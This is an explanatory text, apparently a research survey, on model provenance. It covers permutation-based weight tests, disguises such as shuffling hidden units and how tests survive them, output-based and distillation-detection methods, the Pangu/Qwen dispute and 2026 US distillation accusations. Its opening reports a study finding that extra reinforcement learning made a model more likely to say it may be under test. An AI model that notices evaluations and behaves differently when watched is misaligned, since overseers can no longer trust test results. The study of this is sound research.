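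*Tracing Eval-Awareness Emergence Through Training of OLMo 3* (Bharadwaj and Kirk, 2026) comes closer to a controlled comparison, although it studies behaviour and not activations. Olmo 3.1 Think 32B has the same base model and training data as Olmo 3 Think 32B, and differs only in having about three more weeks of reinforcement learning. The later model is roughly twice as likely to mention that it may be undergoing a test. The additional training very likely caused the increase, since almost everything else was the same, but the comparison doesn't show what in that training was responsible.

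Answering that would require repeating the three-week run with something changed. Ai2 used 224 GPUs for 21 days, or about 113,000 GPU-hours, which few outsiders can afford. Shorter experiments are more realistic. The repository *OLMo-3-32B SFT* holds checkpoints from an outside re-run of the first 100 steps of an earlier stage, in which the model learns from example answers. The re-run used Ai2's data in its original order. Repeating those 100 steps without one kind of document would properly test whether those documents matter at that point. Bharadwaj and Kirk caution that their findings may not apply to frontier models, which companies train quite differently.

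## Testing whether one model was derived from another

Comparing two models' weights can show whether the models share an ancestor, although one model's weights alone show little about its history. The evidence is traces of the random values that the weights held before training. A fine-tuned copy keeps the original's traces even after it has learned new skills, and *Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026) reports that they stay detectable throughout training.

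### Why a direct comparison can fail

Measuring how similar the corresponding numbers in two weight files are can identify an undisguised copy. The test is easy to defeat, however, because the units in a hidden layer can be reordered, along with their weights, without changing the model's output.

Cosine similarity between weights can make two networks that compute the same function look unrelated, because it depends on the order in which the hidden units are listed. A small example network has two inputs, two hidden units and one output, and a hidden unit gives zero if its total is negative. Unit A has incoming weights (2, 1) and an outgoing weight of 1. Unit B has incoming weights (−1, 2) and an outgoing weight of 3. For the input (1, 1), A gives 3 and B gives 1, so the output is 1 × 3 + 3 × 1 = 6. Listing B before A doesn't change the output for this or any other input, because the order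 of addition doesn't matter. But it changes the list of incoming weights from (2, 1, −1, 2) to (−1, 2, 2, 1), and the cosine similarity between those two lists is 0.

Shuffling also disrupts weight comparisons between real models. *Training Leaves Traces* (2026) shuffled the hidden units in fine-tuned versions of Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen2.5. This did not change the models' outputs, but cosine similarity to the base model lost more than 93% of its signal in every case. *FNF* (2026) reports that rescaling has a similar effect. In the small network above, doubling A's incoming weights and halving its outgoing weight would change the file but not the output.

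### A test based on the weights

*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) uses the arbitrary order of hidden units in a statistical test that compares two models. The null hypothesis is that the two models' weights are independent, which is true if each model started from its own random numbers. Everything else about training is treated as fixed, so models with separate random starts count as independent even if they were trained on the same documents or one was trained on the other's answers.

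The test relies on the following argument:

1. Before training, every ordering of a layer's hidden units is equally likely, because the developer draws all their weights in the same way.
2. Standard training methods apply the same rule to every unit, wherever it is in the list. If the units had started in a different order, training would have produced the same model with its units in that order.
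3. So every ordering of the finished model's units was equally likely too.
4. If the second model is independent of the first, it should match the first model's actual order no better than a shuffled one.

In the simplest version, the tester shuffles the first model's units 99 times and compares each shuffled copy with the second model. If the original order matches better than all 99 shuffles, the p-value is 1/100. The p-value is valid whatever the second model's developer did, so the tester can guard against a false accusation without trusting the developer.

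However, 99 shuffles can never give a p-value below 0.01. The faster version pairs each unit in one model with a unit in the other so that the total cosine similarity is as high as possible. In a fine-tuned copy, unit 1 should pair with unit 1, unit 2 with unit 2, and so on. In unrelated models, the pairing is a random ordering. The test statistic is the Spearman correlation between the pairing and the original order:

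r = 1 − 6 Σd² / (h(h² − 1))

Here h is the number of units and d is the distance between a unit's position and its partner's. If units 1, 2, 3 and 4 pair with units 2, 1, 3 and 4, then Σd² = 2 and r = 1 − 12/60 = 0.8. A perfect match among four units would happen by chance once in 24 times, but real layers have thousands of units, so chance is not a plausible explanation for such a match there.

The researchers then combine the p-values from all the layers with Fisher's method, which adds up their logarithms. Weak evidence from many layers can combine into strong evidence. If each of 32 layers gave a p-value of 0.1, the combined p-value would be about 1 in 60 million.

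They tested 21 models with the Llama 7B architecture, which form 210 pairs. Documentation showed that 69 of the pairs were related, and the test gave extremely small p-values for all 69. One of the related models, Llemma, had gone through 750 billion tokens of further training since Llama 2. Some of the comparisons with Llama 2 7B show why weights are better evidence here than outputs:

| Model compared with Llama 2 7B | Related? | Difference in outputs (log scale; higher means more different) | p-value from the weights |
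|---|---|---|---|
| The original Llama 7B | No | −11.10 | 0.60 |
| Amber | No | −10.69 | 0.36 |
| CodeLlama 7B | Yes | −10.62 | Below 10⁻³⁰⁷ |
| Llemma 7B | Yes | −10.24 | Below 10⁻³⁰⁷ |

CodeLlama and Llemma descend from Llama 2, yet their outputs differ more from Llama 2's than Amber's do. The test also found that Miqu-70B, a leaked Mistral model, was related to Llama 2 70B. To check for false positives, the researchers trained two OLMo models on the same data from different random initializations. The weight test gave p-values between 0.64 and 0.82 at four points in training, so shared data alone did not produce a false positive.

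A tiny p-value does not prove copying. If two teams ran the same public training script with the same random seed, their models would start from the same weights even if neither team had seen the other's. The p-value also does not show who copied whom, or whether both models descend from a third. Establishing that requires dated records.

### Tests that survive disguise

A large p-value does not rule out that one model was derived from another, because someone who fine-tunes a stolen model can shuffle its hidden units afterwards. In most current models, each hidden unit multiplies two signals, called the gate and the up projection, so anyone who moves a unit has to move both. Zhu and colleagues therefore offer a second test. It pairs the two models' units once by their gate signals and again by their up signals, then checks whether the two pairings agree. Shuffling changes both pairings in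 the same way, so they still agree.

This test has no mathematical guarantee, but its results on the 141 unrelated pairs were distributed roughly as valid p-values should be. It still detected the relationship after the researchers replaced individual MLP layers of a fine-tuned model with newly trained ones. It can also compare models of different shapes, and identified which layers of Llama 3.1 8B were used in Llama 3.2 3B.

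A cheat could also rotate the whole residual stream. Zhang and Goldstein (2025), in *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology*, handle this by finding the rotation that best lines up the two models' embeddings for the tokens they have in common. For unrelated models, this rotation should be random. For related ones, it should be close to no rotation at all, or to a simple reordering. If t measures how close it is, up to a maximum of d for vectors of d numbers, then

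p = d! × exp(−t²/2)

The factor d! corrects for searching every possible reordering. For vectors of 4,096 numbers, the result becomes significant once t passes about 245, or 6% of the maximum, so a copy could change a great deal and still be detectable. In a version from February 2026, the method classified every pair correctly on LeaFBench, a benchmark for this task. The researchers acknowledge that some combinations of disguises might still evade detection.

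*AWM* (Zeng et al., 2026) also reports perfect scores, on 60 related and 90 unrelated pairs of models, with a method that takes under 30 seconds on one consumer graphics card. With only 90 unrelated pairs tested, the false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 3%, which is too high to accuse a company of theft on this evidence alone.

### A test based on outputs

If the suspect model is available only through an API, the tester can use only its outputs. In *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025) give the suspect and its supposed parent short random prompts with no obvious continuation, and count how often the two choose the same next token. No fixed level of agreement indicates descent, so the tester also measures how often the suspect agrees with several unrelated control models. The suspect counts as derived only if it agrees with the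 supposed parent significantly more often than with every control.

For example, suppose the suspect agrees with the supposed parent on 400 of 1,000 prompts and with the closest control on 300. The difference is about 4.7 standard errors, which is strong evidence. If the test used only 50 prompts and the counts were 20 and 15, the agreement rates would still be 40% and 30%, but the difference would be only about one standard error.

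On two benchmarks with over 600 models in total, the test had a precision of 90–95% (the share of flagged pairs that were derived) and a recall of 80–90% (the share of derived pairs that it flagged). Precision depends on how common derived models are among those tested. For a test that flags 85% of derived models and 5% of unrelated ones, precision is 94% if half of the models tested are derived, but 47% if one in twenty is.

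The test can mistake shared data for descent if the suspect model and its supposed parent were trained on similar data and the controls were not. The benchmarks used models with at most 4 billion parameters and did not include attempts to avoid detection by deliberately altering the outputs.

Newer output-based tests have limits too. *Stemma* (2026) also assumes that nobody has adapted the suspect model to evade it. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) gives exact p-values but requires the original model's training data. Unusual knowledge can be better evidence of copying than any average. Zhang and Goldstein recount a dispute over two vision-language models in which people used rare inscriptions on ancient Chinese oracle bones to test for copying.

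### Pangu Pro MoE and Qwen 2.5 14B

On 30 June 2025, Huawei released the weights of Pangu Pro MoE, a 72-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its MLP blocks (its "experts") for each token. Days later, a group calling itself HonestAGI claimed that Huawei had built the model from Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 14B by "upcycling", or expanding a smaller model into a larger one and training it further. According to zhangxinyue (2025) in TMTPost, the claim's unnamed author claimed to be a Korean student at the University of Costa Rica.

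In *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs*, Yoon, Chun and colleagues (2025) calculated the standard deviation of the weights in each layer's four attention matrices, which gives four curves per model. The correlations between Pangu's curves and Qwen's were 0.867, 0.928, 0.939 and 0.973, an average of 0.927. Most other pairs among the twelve models scored between 0.3 and 0.7. The MLP blocks of Pangu and Qwen also showed similar curves, and a model that Alibaba had openly upcycled kept its parent's pattern.

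Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied the claim on 5 July. It said it had trained Pangu from scratch on Huawei's own Ascend chips and had not continued training another company's model, The Decoder reported. It also said it had followed the relevant standards when referring to other open-source code, according to Yicai Global's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM*. HonestAGI's analysis disappeared from GitHub, though archived copies remain.

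The fingerprint reduces millions of weights to one number per layer, which is one of its weaknesses. Two curves that both rise with depth correlate strongly whatever caused the rise. For example, the sequences 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10, 20, 30, 45 have a correlation of 0.99. Two companies that use similar architectures and training settings might therefore produce similar curves without any copying. Twelve models form only 66 pairs, a small sample for judging how often this happens.

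In *Who Built This Model?*, Chen, Shang and Liu (2026) found that, on the same fingerprint, scores for pairs of independently developed models overlapped substantially with scores for pairs of different-sized models from one series, including at around 0.92. They rescaled the scores, so their 0.92 may not be equivalent to Pangu's 0.927. Their own measure separates the two groups better, but it is nearly the same calculation. It uses the square root of the sum of squared weights, which equals the standard deviation times a constant if the weights average zero. The improvement probably comes mainly from also including the MLP matrices.

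However, Zhang and Goldstein measured 99.6% accuracy for the HonestAGI fingerprint on LeaFBench. The results are compatible if LeaFBench contains few of the hard cases, which are unrelated models with similar recipes. The correlation was therefore a good reason to investigate Huawei's model, but not proof that Huawei had copied Qwen's weights.

The dispute left open whether any of Qwen's weights went into Pangu, even though both models were public. A test that matches individual units or embeddings would be much better evidence. Pangu's different tokenizer complicates such a test, and Yoon and colleagues had to guess that Huawei had started the unmatched embeddings from random values, but the two vocabularies probably share many tokens. A strong match would contradict Huawei's claim to have trained from scratch. Finding no strong match would favour Huawei but not settle the matter, because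 Pangu's reported 13 trillion tokens of training could have erased the similarity. Neither result would show whether Huawei used Alibaba's code properly.

### Why distillation is harder to detect

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The student's weights start from their own random initialization, so the student doesn't inherit the teacher's arrangement of units or embeddings. A weight test will therefore correctly classify the two models as independent, even if every example in the student's last stage of training came from the teacher.

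Distillation passes on a tendency to write like the teacher, but a student can also pick up that tendency from web pages that quote the teacher, or from a third model that somebody else distilled from the teacher.

Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, found that identifying a teacher from the student alone is very hard, but that having an earlier version of the student makes it much easier. They measure how much better the student predicts each candidate teacher's answers than the earlier version did. Suppose the average loss on teacher A's answers fell from 1.0 to 0.6 between the two versions, while on B's it fell from 0.50 to 0.45. The student still predicts B's answers better than A's, but so did the earlier version. The much larger improvement on A's answers points to A as the teacher.

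This method almost always picked the right teacher for 19 students that the researchers distilled themselves. It also picked DeepSeek-R1 from ten candidates as the teacher of all seven publicly documented R1 students they tested. Deciding whether any candidate was the teacher was much harder. When the researchers set the detection threshold without examples from the teacher in question, accuracy fell to 60.5%. When the true teacher was missing from the list, the method wrongly identified another model as the teacher in 5 of 19 cases.

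The method also needs the teacher's written reasoning. When the researchers gave it only R1's final answers, its accuracy in identifying the teacher fell to zero. Many closed models show users only a summary of their reasoning or none at all, so this is a serious limitation in the cases that matter most commercially. Rawat and colleagues also found signs that Alibaba's QwQ-32B had learned from R1, but they call such results preliminary because today's models may all have learned from one another. (One of the researchers works at OpenAI, which has an interest in detecting distillation.)

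A developer could also fingerprint a model in advance. *Antidistillation Fingerprinting* (Xu and Robey, 2026) describes a way to adjust a teacher model's choice of words, with little loss of quality, so that any student model trained on its answers picks up a detectable pattern. This only helps with answers the teacher gives after the developer adds the fingerprint.

### The US accusations of September 2026

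On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI) of distilling American models on an industrial scale. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* reports that Moonshot allegedly drew on 18 American models, including Anthropic's Fable 5, to train its Kimi models. *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (Stan, 2026) adds that Z.AI allegedly extracted billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus.

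The reported evidence concerns traffic rather than weights. The agencies describe fraudulent accounts, proxies, and requests spread across several services. Anthropic's earlier accusation, in February, also concerned traffic, which Lawfare puts at 16 million exchanges across 24,000 fraudulent accounts, or about 670 per account.

China rejected the accusations. Mao Ning of the foreign ministry told the US to stop making "unfounded accusations or smears", according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). Chen and Li (2026) reported in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, published by the state-run Global Times, that the commerce ministry called the claims groundless and described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies also use. The ministry also accused Washington of a double standard and threatened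 countermeasures.

The US and Chinese governments are partly arguing about different things. Distillation is legal and, as the US agencies acknowledge, common. The agencies object to its scale and to the alleged evasion of access restrictions. There is public evidence that some distillation took place. *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (AsiaOne, 2026) carries the findings of a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents. In one 2024 paper, university researchers described using about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 to help train a version of Qwen. Alibaba's own researchers wrote in 2025 that they had used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to generate training material for smaller Qwen models. These papers are better evidence of distillation than any fingerprint, but they do not show how much it contributed to the companies' main products. A US official told Reuters that Washington sees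 distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with the developers called it one factor among several.

Account logs can show that a company collected millions of answers, but not that it trained a particular model on them. American developers could test for such training using the weights that several of the accused companies publish. The developers have records of the answers they sent to suspicious accounts, and could generate similar answers that they never send to anyone. They could then compare how well an earlier and a later Kimi model predict each set. If the later model improved more on the answers that were sent, a general similarity in style could not explain the difference. Finding no difference would be only weak evidence that the model wasn't trained on the answers, because models forget much of the exact text they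 train on.

### Whether similar lenses are evidence of common descent

CKA measures how similarly two models' lens vectors are related to one another. Elie Bakouch found CKA scores of 0.5 to 0.7 between different trained models, along with similar blocks of layers, so a score of 0.6 is no reason to suspect copying or a shared ancestor.

CKA ignores rotations, so rotating a copied model's embeddings does not hide their similarity to the original. But it also discards the coordinates, which hold much of the evidence that two models started from the same random initialization. The remaining relations between tokens are weaker evidence, because any two models trained on large amounts of English will probably place "spider" close to "web".

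Interpreting a high score requires a baseline of unrelated pairs with the same architecture, size and tokenizer as the suspect pair, and similar training data, because similarity in any of these might raise the score. The p-value comes from the same formula as in the comparison with random networks, so nineteen unrelated pairs could give 0.05 at best. Pairs that share a model are not independent, so the 45 pairs from ten models provide less evidence than 45 independent pairs would. If someone compares a suspect with 50 unrelated models, two or three will pass the 5% threshold by chance.

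The Pythia models would make a good first baseline, since some of them differ only in their random seeds. If lenses for two such models scored 0.95, the same score between two companies' models would be weak evidence of copying. The comparison should also include known fine-tunes, to show how high the score is when models share an ancestor. For a practical accusation, though, comparing lenses is unnecessary, because anyone who can fit a lens to both models already has both sets of weights and can run a test designed to detect descent.
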